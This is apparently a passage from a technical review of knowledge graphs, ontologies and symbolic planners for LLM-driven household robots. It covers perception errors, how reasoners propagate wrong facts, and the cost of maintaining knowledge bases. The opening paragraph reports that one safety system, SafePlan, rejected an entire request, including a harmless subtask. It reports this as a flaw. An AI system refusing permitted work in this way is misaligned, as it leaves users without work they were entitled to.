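A rule can also be wrong. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. RoboGuard uses a language model to translate general safety principles into formal rules for the scene, but here the model reversed the rule and forbade the robot to switch the oven off. The checker enforced that rule exactly and approved the whole plan. Another system, SafePlan, detected the hazard but rejected the entire request, including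 the harmless part about the mitt.

Taheri and colleagues' own system, RuleGraph, splits a request into parts, drops the unsafe ones and plans for the rest. It completed all 40 requests in a test where none had unsafe parts, so it isn't simply refusing a lot. But RuleGraph is weak evidence for symbolic enforcement, because a language model judges whether each plan obeys the safety rules. A program checks only physical preconditions, such as whether the robot's hands are empty.

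An engineer could easily have caught the oven error before the rule reached a robot by testing the formula on two one-step plans, one that switches the oven on and one that switches it off, and seeing which it blocked.

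## Do the symbols match what the robot faces?

A safety reasoner can apply its rules correctly and still approve microwaving a metal bowl if the software that interprets camera images has recorded the bowl as glass. Most of the experiments described so far skip that software because a simulator supplies the objects and their relations. In a real kitchen, the robot has to infer them from camera images.

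### From camera image to stored fact

For the cup in the cupboard, the work has roughly five stages.

| Stage | What the software does | What can go wrong with the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds the objects in the image | A saucepan hides the cup, so it gets no entry |
| Naming | Gives each object a word | The cup becomes a "bowl" |
| Typing | Matches the word to a class in the ontology | "Mug" matches only Container, so a query for a Cup misses it |
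| Position | Works out coordinates, then a relation such as *isInsideOf* | The cup stands near the shelf's edge and ends up "on" the counter below |
| Update | Decides whether the object is already known, and replaces old facts | The software takes cup_3 for a new cup and stores it twice |

*General-Purpose Robotic Navigation via LVLM-Orchestrated Perception, Reasoning, and Acting* (Lange, Yildiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind for a robot exploring simulated homes. A language model reads the task and lists the objects the robot is likely to meet. A detection program looks for those objects in the camera images, and another program traces the outline of each one. Software then projects the outlines onto a map of the home. Outlines locate partly hidden objects, such as a bed half behind a wall, better than rectangles do. But an object that the language model left off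 its list never reaches the graph, even if it is clearly visible in the camera images.

In the tests in *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), vision-language models, which read images as well as text, identified objects very reliably but did substantially worse at relations, such as which block stands on which. The pipeline checks relations only among objects it has already found, so if it misses a cup, it also misses all the cup's relations.

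*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese et al., 2025) measures how such errors affect a plan. In one setup, a vision-language model fills in the PDDL state by answering yes-or-no questions about the image ("Is the agent holding a bowl?"), and Fast Downward plans from the answers. The model checks each action's preconditions before the robot acts and its effects afterwards. If a check fails, the model rebuilds the whole state and the planner starts again. In the other setup, the model chooses the actions itself from the image.

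The symbolic planner solved 46% of Blocksworld puzzles, while the model on its own solved 9%. On simulated household tasks, the planner solved 5% and the model 34%. The figures are averaged over five open-weight models and several ways of prompting them. Better models would raise all four figures, but the reversal matters more than the exact scores. OntoPlan's planner had a wide lead over model-written plans when the store was complete and correct. On the household tasks, the planner lost because its facts came from a model's reading of images.

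Small error rates are enough to do this. If a model answered each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all of a 20-fact state right only 36% of the time. One wrong "no" can make the planner give up on a task the robot could have done. Merler and colleagues add that a model planning directly can fall back on what it has learned from text about household tasks. The household robot saw only part of the room at any moment, but the simulator gave both arrangements correct information about everything out of view, so a real robot would have had a harder time.

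### What a reasoner does with a wrong fact

Makni and Hendler point out in *Deep learning for noise-tolerant RDFS reasoning* that reasoners treat their input data as true. If perception software records cup_3 in cupboard_2 when it is in cupboard_1, the wrong triple is still well formed and breaks no rule about cups and cupboards, so a reasoner working only from the triples accepts it. OntoPlan made a similar mistake when matching a user's words to its store. It chose dining_table_58, but the benchmark's target was dining_table_57. Because both are dining tables, the planner still found a valid plan, but it used the wrong table.

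*Efficient Knowledge Graph Validation via Cross-Graph Representation Learning* (2020) describes an extraction program that stored the false claim that "two million people" is shorter than "Washington". A type check accepted the claim because the graph listed both as persons. A rule then used the claim to add a second false fact to the graph, that Washington is taller than two million people.

A reasoner can detect an error when stored facts contradict the ontology, for example when the ontology allows a cup only one location and the knowledge base lists two. But it can't determine which location is right, so a person or a sensor has to check where the cup is.

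The rules that reduce a robot's work can also spread its mistakes. Suppose a real robot using OntoPlan's rules drops the cup in the hall and its software misses the fall. The store still records the cup as being in the robot's hand, so each time the robot enters a new room, the reasoner changes the cup's recorded location to that room.

Paulheim and Bizer (2013), in *Type Inference on Noisy RDF Data*, applied three standard inference rules to the entry for Germany in DBpedia, a large knowledge graph that software extracts from Wikipedia. The rules produced 23 types for Germany, and only three were correct. The others included mountain, stadium, record label and military conflict. "Mountain" came from a single statement that gave Germany as the mountain where a river rises. DBpedia had more than 38,000 statements about Germany, and at most 20 wrong ones, about 0.05%, were enough to produce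 the 20 wrong types.

Their remedy was to let the statements vote. In its simplest form, the confidence that a thing *r* has type *T* is

conf(*T*, *r*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *P*(*T* | *p*)

where the sum runs over the *N* relations that *r* takes part in, and *P*(*T* | *p*) is the share of things with relation *p* that have type *T*. The mountain triple then has a weight of one in 38,000. A refined version gives more weight to relations that are good evidence of type, and typically got 95% to 99% of its inferred types right with a suitable cut-off. A cup in a household graph may have only five triples, though, so one bad triple would have a fifth of the vote. A robot could collect more votes by looking at the cup from several angles before it commits to a type.

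A planner can sometimes reveal an error that a reasoner misses. *SCOPE* (2026) treats a planner's failure as a sign that the scene graph lacks a relation or contains an impossible starting state. The software adds the missing facts and plans again. This works for generating training data, which is SCOPE's purpose, because an invented scene only has to be consistent. But a real robot that recorded a cup in the cupboard because its plan needed one there might open the door and find nothing. A planning failure would still be a good reason for the robot to look again, but it can't reveal errors that leave the goal reachable, such as a cup recorded in the wrong cupboard.

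### Naming 125 kitchen objects from a file

In *From USD Scenes to Knowledge Graphs*, Shuai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the typing stage on its own. They asked language models to assign each of 125 objects to a class in SOMA-HOME, a household extension of the SOMA ontology. The objects came from a well-known kitchen scene that Pixar published in Universal Scene Description (USD), a file format for 3D scenes. The prompt listed 94 classes with short descriptions. The models were not trained for the task and saw no pictures of the scene.

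The researchers ran the test with the original object names, with shortened names and with bare codes. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5-27B against a hand-made dictionary and a program that picks the class whose name is closest in meaning.

| Object names | Example | Language models | Closest meaning | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | CupCBlue_1 | 90–96% | 67% | 9% |
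| Abbreviated | cpcbl1 | 49–89% | 14% | 0% |
| Opaque | obj_042 | 6–48% | 2% | 0% |

With descriptive names, the models would save an engineer most of the work. The range in the last row reflects what else the prompt contained. Given only the code, the models got 6% right, except for Qwen in its reasoning mode, which repeated itself and then wrote meaningless text until it reached its length limit. When the prompt also gave each object's size, mass, position and place in the file, they got 17% to 48% right.

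The researchers tested this apparent reasoning about shape and size by supplying one kind of information at a time, always with opaque names for the objects.

| Information in the prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| Names of neighbouring objects and of the groups the object belongs to | 21–54% |
| Size and mass | 4–17% |
| Position | 4–9% |
| Neighbours and groups, with their names also replaced by codes | 0–6% |
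| Everything, with neighbours' and groups' names replaced by codes | 8–25% |

The models relied on the names around an object to identify it. If obj_042 belongs to a group called Sink_grp, a sink is a good guess, but that guess depends on the group's name. Gemini 3 Flash did better with the neighbouring names alone (54%) than with size, mass and position added (48%). Sizes helped mainly with unusual objects, such as a refrigerator 1.9 metres tall. For cups, bowls and flower pots, the models often fell back on a broad class such as Crockery. A broad class is enough for a rule that crockery goes down before food, but a search for a cup would miss the object.

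The study covers one kitchen, with one run per setting, and the models' training data may have included Pixar's file. It also doesn't measure how well a model recognises a cup by sight, since a bounding box gives very little information about shape. It does show that the high scores depend on names that a person typed. Objects in a real home have no file names, so a vision program would have to name them, and it would make some errors.

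### Linking scene graphs to a robot's ontology

Nguyen and colleagues also depend on names. Their software takes an object's name from a scene file, puts it into a phrase such as "a mug in a room", and sends the phrase to a program that turns text into triples. If the result links to an entry in DBpedia, the software follows links to other knowledge graphs and ontologies. Otherwise, it compares the name with a list of words for each class. A person can then review the suggestions on a web page and add or remove labels. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assume that the names mean something to people and that the robot has access to all the data about its environment.

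With the labels in place, the robot can answer questions such as which objects it needs for breakfast. The query accepts anything that is a breakfast food, contains one or is a tool for eating one. Its most useful result is a cereal box. The scene file lists the box but no cereal. The robot fetches the box because the ontology records that cereal boxes typically contain cereal, so it would also fetch an empty one.

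Nguyen and colleagues scanned the relevant objects, rebuilt them in a simulator, and then used the system to prepare breakfast with a real robot. Their reasoner always gives the same output for the same input, which they argue makes it more reliable than a language model. But if a label is wrong, the reasoner will give the same wrong answer every time. They don't report how often the suggested labels were right, or any trial against a language model.

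### When a model writes the graph from pictures

Martorana, Urgese and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Bots*, went from images to triples directly. They gave five multimodal systems pictures of a simulated kitchen, an ontology called OntoBOT and the task of tidying up. Each system had to write one graph of the kitchen and another of the actions to take. The researchers tried four ways of combining a model with the ontology:

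- The model describes the images in words, and a program extracts triples from the description.
- The model describes the images, then writes the graph with the whole ontology in its prompt.
- The model does the same, but software retrieves only the relevant parts of the ontology.
- The model writes the graph straight from the images and the ontology.

They ran every setup ten times. *Compliance* is the share of a graph's classes and relations that exist in the ontology, and *coverage* is the share of the ontology's classes and relations that the graph uses. These are the medians:

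| System | Compliance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA with LLaMA 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0 | 0 |

Results depended as much on the method as on the model. No LLaMA system produced compliant output when extracting triples from a description. Retrieving parts of the ontology worked reasonably well with the LLaMA models but failed completely with the GPT models, and Martorana and colleagues suspect a fault in their setup caused that failure. Results also varied between identical runs, most of all for the three weaker systems but also for o1 and Maverick.

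Martorana and colleagues conclude that newer models don't guarantee better graphs, because Scout did not differ significantly from the older combination of LLaVA and LLaMA 3. The evidence for this is thin, since Scout's median compliance was 0.51, against 0 for the older combination, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean the two perform equally. Maverick, released alongside Scout, did far better than the older combination. A safer conclusion is that a model's age is a poor guide to how it will handle a particular ontology.

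A graph can also score 100% for compliance and be wrong, for example by putting the water bottle in the refrigerator when it is on the table. One of Maverick's graphs lists two jars only as objects, which is compliant but doesn't help a robot find the jam. One of o1's action graphs has the robot pick up the jam before it opens the refrigerator, which a one-handed robot can't do. None of its five "putting down" actions records where the object should go. The researchers' validation rules check that actions have the required parts, which apparently don't include a destination.

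### When the store contains no cup

Suppose someone asks for a cup and the robot's knowledge store lists none. Because of its closed-world assumption, a planner will report that the task is impossible. That report is useful only if the robot has looked everywhere. Otherwise, the robot should search the most likely places and ask the user if that fails.

Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *MemPlan*, found a way to make an ordinary planner do the searching. They tested it in text games, where the robot reads a description of its surroundings and types commands. For a missing cup, the method would work like this:

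1. The software adds a placeholder, unknown_cup_1, to the PDDL problem and puts it in a fictional location.
2. An extra action lets the planner suppose that the cup is in a particular place, provided the robot hasn't already searched there.
3. Each supposition has a cost, so the planner prefers likely places.
4. The robot carries out only the first action of the plan, reads what happened, and plans again. If the cup wasn't there, the software marks the place as searched.

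The cost of checking a place is

cost = 1 + 10 × max(0, 0.5 − *score*)

The score measures how closely the request matches a text description of the place and of the things the robot remembers there. Checking a place carries a penalty of 1 if it scores 0.5 or more, and 4 if it scores 0.2. The software rescales the scores so that the best candidate always scores 1, which means at least one place has a penalty of 1 even if no place is promising.

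On ALFWorld, MemPlan completed all 134 household tasks in an average of 6.9 steps. GPT-5.1, acting step by step in the ReAct style, completed 98.5% in 10.9 steps. The ablations used seven tasks from another game, TextWorld, with three runs of each:

| Version | Score | Steps | Repeated searches per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | 31 | 0 |
| Every place costs the same | 1.00 | 38 | 1 |
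| Without remembered failures | 0.64 | 60 | 12 |
| Without placeholders | 0.27 | – | 0 |
| Without the trained reader that turns descriptions into facts | 0.55 | 60 | 3 |

Without placeholders, the planner had no object to plan for, and every run reached a dead end. When it couldn't remember failures, it kept returning to places it had already searched. A good guess about where to look first saved only seven steps in a small game, though it would save more in a house with forty cupboards.

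The ablation of the reader is the most relevant to real robots. The game describes a cupboard's contents in a sentence, and a model trained on 17,000 examples turned such sentences into facts with an F1 score of 0.90 to 0.95. Without that training, its score fell by almost half. A camera looking into a dark cupboard gives a robot much less information. Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge that their exclusions are absolute, so if the robot misses a cup behind a saucepan, it won't look in that cupboard again. Lowering the cupboard's priority, which they suggest for future work, would be safer and would also allow for someone putting a cup there after the robot has checked.

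Language models that manage the search themselves can fail in a different way, by trying to discover objects that the scene graph already contains. This was the main cause of failure in *LookPlanGraph* (2025), where software updates the graph as the robot moves. MemPlan's planner has no reason to do this, since an object with a known location needs no placeholder.

### What the graph leaves out

Lange and colleagues tested how much worse a robot performs when it has only symbols to work with. Their system, ARNA, lets GPT-4o use a robot's tools to explore a simulated home and answer multiple-choice questions about it. ARNA keeps a scene graph, camera images and an occupancy grid, a map of free and blocked floor space that the model receives as an image.

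| Version | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| Without the scene graph | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Without the occupancy grid | 33% | 15% | 52% |
| Without any images, including the grid | 10% | 49% | 41% |

The scene graph was clearly useful, since removing it lowered the score by 36 points. Removing the images lowered it by 67, even though the model still had the graph and written descriptions of what the camera saw. That drop somewhat overstates the value of photographs, because the floor map was removed too. GPT-4o got 40% right with no information about the home, so a version scoring 10% had problems beyond missing information.

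Systems that received a finished record of the home instead of exploring it give a cleaner comparison. GPT-4o scored 45% with a scene graph written as text, 5 points more than with no information about the home, and 66% with 50 well-chosen camera frames. The questions were about what a home looks like, which favours pictures. A question such as where Ana left her mug yesterday would favour the stored record.

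When a robot handles objects, the information missing from its knowledge graph is mostly physical. The triple that puts cup_3 in cupboard_1 doesn't record which way the handle points, whether the cup is wedged against a plate, or whether it is wet. An engineer can add measurements to a graph, and *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) argues that a graph for combined task and motion planning needs a dense metric model of the scene as well as objects and relations. Contact and force are harder to store because they change as the fingers close, so the robot has to sense them during the movement.

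In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a system using scene graphs nearly always produced feasible plans and handled the graph without error. The robot still failed some tasks in cluttered scenes because it bumped into movable objects that its motion planning did not treat as obstacles.

Simulating the plan can catch some of these failures before the robot moves. *PerceptTwin* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds the scene in a simulator and runs the plan there. The system rejected a plan to put a traffic cone on top of a dumpster because the robot was too short to reach. In a related experiment, people predicted whether plans would succeed, and some misjudged a plan for a robot they knew had only one arm. The researchers' explanation is that people read the name of the skill, PickUp, and imagined what they could do with two hands.

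## What does a knowledge base cost to build and keep current?

A robot's knowledge base is useful only if a person or program fills it and corrects it when things move. The engineers who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s found this the slowest part of the job and called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts had to put into words what they did by habit, and engineers had to turn each statement into a rule that fit with the others.

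Cyc was the largest attempt to build a knowledge base by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to write everyday knowledge as logical axioms. In 1995 he reported that it had taken about 100 person-years to produce roughly a million axioms about 100,000 concepts. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 11 minutes per axiom. Robot developers have little reason to repeat this work, since the training data of large language models already includes much of the same knowledge.

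Later projects got their facts more cheaply. ConceptNet grew out of a website where volunteers typed in sentences, and DBpedia uses software to collect its facts, but both contain mistakes that a trained engineer would probably not have made.

No public knowledge base contains the facts about a particular house or robot, so someone has to supply them. How much work that takes depends on what has changed.

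### A moved key, a new building, a new skill

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that matching an ontology to a PDDL domain, as OntoPlan does, adds a modelling cost. Their account separates three kinds of change:

| What changes | Example | What needs editing |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the house | Someone drops a key into a vase | A few facts about the key |
| The site | The robot moves to another building | All the facts about rooms, doors and objects, but no classes or actions |
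| The concepts or skills | The robot learns to wipe tables | The ontology and the PDDL domain, together |

Adding the key to the knowledge base takes little effort because the reasoner derives most of the facts about it. In OntoPlan, the software adds two triples, one giving the key's type and one putting it inside the vase. The reasoner then derives at least nine more, including the key's room, floor and building. In a real house, the harder part is noticing the key, which takes a camera in the right place or a person who mentions it.

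Adding a building takes more data entry. OntoPlan used one schema and 16 actions for all five of its buildings, and software translated the buildings' existing annotations, which covered 397 objects, into facts. The team added about 1,500 more objects by hand to make the scenes fuller, but doesn't report how long that took.

Wiping tables looks like a small addition, but it spreads through the whole system. The PDDL domain needs something like this:

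```
(:action wipe
  :parameters (?s - Surface ?t - Cloth)
  :precondition (and (isDirty ?s) (isClear ?s) (holding ?t))
  :effect (not (isDirty ?s)))
```

If the ontology has no class Cloth and no properties *isDirty* and *isClear*, an engineer has to add all three. The existing actions must change so that *placeOn* records that the surface is no longer clear and picking up the last object makes it clear again. If the engineer forgets to change *placeOn*, the planner may have the robot wipe a table with a cup on it. The engineer also has to add the new predicates to OntoPlan's instructions to its language model, which list the predicates the model may use. The robot also needs a vision program that can tell a dirty table from a clean one.

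A new building can require new concepts as well as new facts. None of OntoPlan's 16 actions calls a lift, so if the robot has to take one, someone must edit the domain as well as enter facts about the building.

### One site and fifty

A rough formula separates the costs that a developer pays once from those that grow with every site:

*C* = *S* + *n* × [*B* + *T* × (*u* × *c* + *f* × *d*)]

*S* is the cost of the schema, which here means the ontology, the PDDL domain and the testing of both. There are *n* sites, and each costs *B* to describe. Over *T* months, each site needs *u* corrections a month, which cost *c* each, and has *f* failures a month because of stale facts, which cost *d* each. For example, the robot might search the cupboard for a cup that somebody has put in the dishwasher.

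The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the schema takes 600 hours. One of OntoPlan's houses has 2,908 entered facts, which would take 24 hours to type at half a minute each, and 16 hours of checking would bring *B* to 40 hours. People correct 90 facts a month at two minutes each, and four failures a month cost half an hour each. These are the hours for one year:

| | One site | Fifty sites |
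|---|---|---|
| Schema | 600 | 600 |
| Describing the sites | 40 | 2,000 |
| Corrections | 36 | 1,800 |
| Failures from stale facts | 24 | 1,200 |
| Total | 700 | 5,600 |
| Total per site | 700 | 112 |

The schema accounts for 86% of the hours at one site but 11% across fifty, where corrections and failures account for 54%. Halving the schema work would therefore save 43% of the total hours at one site and 5% across fifty. Halving the hours spent on corrections and failures would save 4% at one site and 27% across fifty.

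The time spent on corrections also affects the time lost to failures. If the owners make only half the corrections, each site saves an hour and a half a month. If failures double as a result, the site loses an extra two hours a month, which is more than it saved.

Some facts go stale too fast to be worth entering by hand. If a thing moves at random, once every *m* days on average, and never returns to the same place, the chance that a record is still right after *t* days is

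*P* = e^(−*t*/*m*)

If a cup is moved once a day on average, a day-old record of its location has a 37% chance of still being correct, compared with more than 99.9% for a cupboard moved once in ten years. It therefore makes sense to pay a person to record where cupboards are, but cups are worth recording only if the robot does it as a by-product of its work, for instance by updating the knowledge base whenever it puts one down.

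The formula also holds only if one schema fits every site. If five of the fifty sites each need a new concept that takes 30 hours to add and test, the total rises by 150 hours. The sites also share the file, so a mistake in editing *placeOn* for one building could spoil plans in all the others.

Most of this work isn't specific to ontologies. A plain text inventory would take about as long to write and go stale just as fast. The extra work for formal knowledge is mainly *S*, plus giving each object a class. For a single home, that makes a hand-built ontology hard to justify unless somebody else has already written the schema or a program can write most of it.

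### Reading the robot's own description file

Most robots come with a Unified Robot Description Format (URDF) file, which lists the robot's rigid parts, called links, and the joints between them. The file may record that two links with "finger" in their names connect to a third with "palm" in its name, but not that together they make a gripper. People infer that from the names. Dussard and Sarthou had the small model gpt-oss:20b do the same and fill an ontology with the result.

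For sensors, the software first collects the links at the tips of the robot's branches, and the model selects those that look like sensors. The model then finds the link where each sensor joins the body and assigns the sensor a class from the ontology, working level by level from broad to narrow. Next it merges links that belong to one device, such as the colour and depth parts of a single camera, and classifies the device as a whole. Before writing the triples, a program checks that no other links branch off from the device. The model answers each question several times, and the software takes the majority answer. It then repeats these steps for grippers and hands.

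The software found 10 sensors on the TIAGo robot, 12 on PR2 and 26 on Pepper. Some labels were wrong. The model classed Pepper's chest button, which people press, as a bumper, which detects collisions. On TIAGo and PR2, it classed the reference point that marks where the gripper acts as a tool housing, although that point is not a physical part. Choosing classes level by level contributed to these errors, because a wrong choice near the top rules out the right class further down.

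Every wrong label was still a valid class in the ontology, so checking labels against the vocabulary could not catch the errors. Dussard and Sarthou suggest adding a rule that bumpers belong on a robot's base, which would flag the chest button. They give no overall accuracy rate, so an engineer would have to check all 48 sensor entries, though this is still much quicker than writing them. It saves time only once per robot model, because identical robots can share one description, apart from any modifications.

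### Action definitions written with a model's help

Action definitions are harder to automate, since a wrong one can spoil every plan that uses it. *A Temporal Planning Framework for Multi-Agent Systems via LLM-Aided Knowledge Base Management* (Saccon, Tikna and colleagues, 2025) describes PLANTOR, which turns an English description of a job into a Prolog knowledge base. The jobs were stacking blocks and building an arch with several robot arms.

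The model writes the knowledge base in two stages. The high-level part contains the starting state, the goal and actions such as moving a block from one place to another. The low-level part breaks each action into steps for a particular robot. To move a block, for example, the robot moves its arm, closes the gripper, moves the arm again and opens the gripper. A developer who changes robots can replace only the low-level part.

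GPT-4o got six of seven high-level knowledge bases right. The seventh needed one edit because an action lacked the condition that the top piece of the arch is on the table. Only two of the seven low-level knowledge bases were right. The other five each contained one to four distinct errors and needed 8 to 18 edits, roughly one edit for every 13 to 26 predicates in the finished files. An older version of GPT-4 got none of the 14 right.

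Many of the edits corrected the same error. In the low-level steps, GPT-4o treated the arm's starting position in one example, (4, 4), as a general rule. Both coordinates had to be replaced with wildcards in every action that the model had broken down, so one file with four such actions needed eight edits, and another with five needed ten. Newer models would probably make this error less often.

People check each stage. They load the file into the planner, and if it finds no plan, debugging tools help them trace the cause. This check catches the (4, 4) error, which blocks plans, but it is a poor way to find a missing precondition, because removing a condition usually makes more plans possible. An engineer who knows Prolog has to find that kind of error by reading the definitions. After corrections, two real robot arms built a three-block arch from a plan that PLANTOR produced.

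### Telling the robot what is in the room

People can also supply facts in ordinary language. In *Robot Situation and Task Awareness using Large Language Models and Ontologies*, by Molina, Ruiz-Celada and colleagues, a user describes the room or the goal, which helps when the robot's cameras have missed something. GPT-4o-mini extracts the objects, then their properties, then the relations between them. Software adds these to an OWL ontology, a reasoner infers further facts, and a program writes the PDDL problem file. If the model's word for an object matches no class, the software picks the class with the closest meaning, so a black pan becomes a Skillet.

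One step makes the same kind of inference that classified a table as a robot in RDF Schema. The ontology uses *in* for things in a location, such as a pot in the fridge, and *inside* for one object inside another, such as a fork in a cup. If the user says that a pot is in the fridge, the software adds the class Location to the fridge, because *in* requires a location. This is sensible for a fridge, but if the model chose *in* for the fork, the software would also classify the cup as a Location, and the planner could then treat it as a place to put a plate.

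Molina and colleagues do not report an error rate or any trials with users. An expert still writes the PDDL domain, and the software only warns when one of the domain's predicates has no counterpart in the ontology. The method lowers *B* and the effort each correction takes, but it shifts the work of correction from an engineer to the people in the house, who may tire of reporting every change, such as a moved cup.

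### What nobody has measured

Research on language models and ontologies has concentrated on writing the schema. *Large Language Models for Ontology Engineering* (Li, Garijo and Poveda-Villalón, 2025) reviewed 36 papers containing 49 studies of particular tasks. Of these, 31 dealt with building ontologies, 12 with deciding what an ontology should cover, five with documenting it and one with maintaining it. In the maintenance study, the model turned experts' reports on an ontology into a list of improvements, but it never received the ontology itself.

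That count probably understates the work on upkeep, because the reviewers excluded papers that were mainly about extending existing ontologies or filling knowledge graphs. Their search also ended in May 2025, and most of the studies used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Still, the imbalance is a problem for anyone with many sites, because their costs are mostly upkeep. The studies used different tasks, data and measures, and some published neither their code nor their full test procedure, so their results can't be combined into a general error rate. Only a few had people work with the model, usually to correct its output or supply what it needed.

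None of these projects kept a robot's knowledge base running in a building for months and counted the hours people spent on it. Neither did Nam and colleagues, whose store was complete and correct from the start. The values of *u* and *f* in the formula are therefore guesses. To measure them, researchers could log every correction and its cause, trace each failed task to a stale fact or to something else, and run a second robot in the same building that looks for things afresh each time. The second robot is needed to show whether the upkeep is worthwhile, since five hours of it a month would be justified if searching takes ten hours but not if it takes two.

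### Borrowing a schema

Sharing a schema means fewer groups have to build their own. *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (Martorana, Tiddi and colleagues, 2025) introduces OntoBOT, the ontology that the models in *Bridging Bots* had to follow. OntoBOT borrows most of its vocabulary from SOMA, the general-purpose ontology DOLCE, and others that describe procedures and robot software. It adds only three classes and seven properties, most of them to connect what an action requires, what an object allows and what a robot can do.

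The team tested it on two kitchen jobs, preparing breakfast and tidying up afterwards, and four robots. They asked which robots could do each job:

| Robot | What it lacks | Breakfast | Tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIAGo | Nothing these jobs need | Yes | Yes |
| HSR | Pouring | No | Yes |
| UR3 | Opening and closing | No | No |
| Stretch | Holding, or else opening, closing and pouring | No | No |

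Describing the kitchen jobs took 421 triples, and describing the four robots took 50 in total. Adding a fifth robot would therefore take about a dozen more, and the job descriptions would not change. This is good evidence that, on paper, reuse can take little extra work. However, the test consisted only of queries, and no robot prepared breakfast. A fact such as "can pour" also doesn't establish that a gripper fits around a particular milk bottle. A short Python script made the final comparison between what a job needs and what a robot offers, so a spreadsheet could have given the same answers.

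The last row of the table has two entries because the paper contradicts itself. According to its description of Stretch, the robot can hold things, but there is no evidence that it can open, close or pour. The results list opening and closing among Stretch's abilities, but not holding. Stretch fails both jobs either way, so the mistake doesn't show up in the answers to the team's main question. If specialists can make errors in 50 triples, a store of several thousand needs regular checking.

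### Why ontologies are hard to combine

McCain, Jaldi and colleagues point out in *Towards a Modular Ontology for Autonomous Robotic Orchestration* that many robot ontologies are difficult to reuse. A large, tightly connected ontology can commit its users to details that don't suit them, or be so vague that two projects interpret it differently. KnowRob's developers first built on OpenCyc, the free part of Cyc, and later moved to a foundation based on DOLCE. Using an outside schema saves work at the start, but changing it later means revising whatever depends on the old classes.

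Ontologies can define the same word differently, which makes them harder to combine. According to Martorana and colleagues, SOMA and similar ontologies often treat an affordance as a fixed label on an object, such as a drawer being openable. OntoBOT treats it as a relation between an object and a robot able to act on it, so the team defined its own Affordance class instead of using SOMA's directly. An engineer who merged the two without noticing the difference could conclude that every robot can open the drawer. SOMA also has a class for capabilities, but McCain and colleagues found it too abstract for assigning tasks to robots and began designing a replacement. Both groups wanted to encourage reuse, but both wrote new definitions that the next project will have to reconcile with the old ones.

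IEEE's 1872 family of standards describes what a robot is and what tasks it performs, but has no explicit concepts for its hardware, according to Dussard, Clodic and Sarthou (2026) in *Taxonomy-Agnostic Neurosymbolic Grounding of Robot Kinematics*. A team that adopts the standards still has to find or invent classes for grippers, wheels and cameras.

URDF2Ontology, which extends the earlier work on description files, lets each team keep its own vocabulary. The user supplies any ontology's classes and relations, and the language model sorts the robot's parts into them, starting with sensors, then grippers and hands, then wheels or legs, and finally arms and other body parts. After each round, the software removes the parts already sorted so that the model has fewer to process, partly because the model handles long inputs badly. When its developers included the 150 touch sensors in the skin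 of iCub, a humanoid robot, the model produced meaningless code, and they had to filter those sensors out.

The method is designed for any taxonomy, but the team tested it on five robots with only one, which they had written themselves. It reduced PR2's 82 links to 61 entries and correctly identified both arms and the head. It classed PR2's two lidars as the more general "laser range finder", although the ontology had a class for lidar, because the part names contained only the word "laser". Ingenuity, the helicopter that flew on Mars, has joints in its landing legs, so the software gave it a four-legged base as well as a rotor. Dussard and colleagues consider this an accurate description of its shape, but a program choosing a robot for a task that requires walking might select the helicopter.

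The software doesn't run a reasoner on its output, so it can't yet detect entries that contradict the ontology. It also fails on files whose parts have names like link_01, for the same reason that models struggled with coded object names in Pixar's kitchen. The team reports a large reduction in manual work but doesn't give hours or an accuracy rate.

If the approach works with other taxonomies, it would make changing ontologies easier. A project that moved to a new foundation, as KnowRob did, could rerun the software to describe its robots in the new classes. Its engineers would still have to rewrite the queries, rules and PDDL domain that used the old classes.
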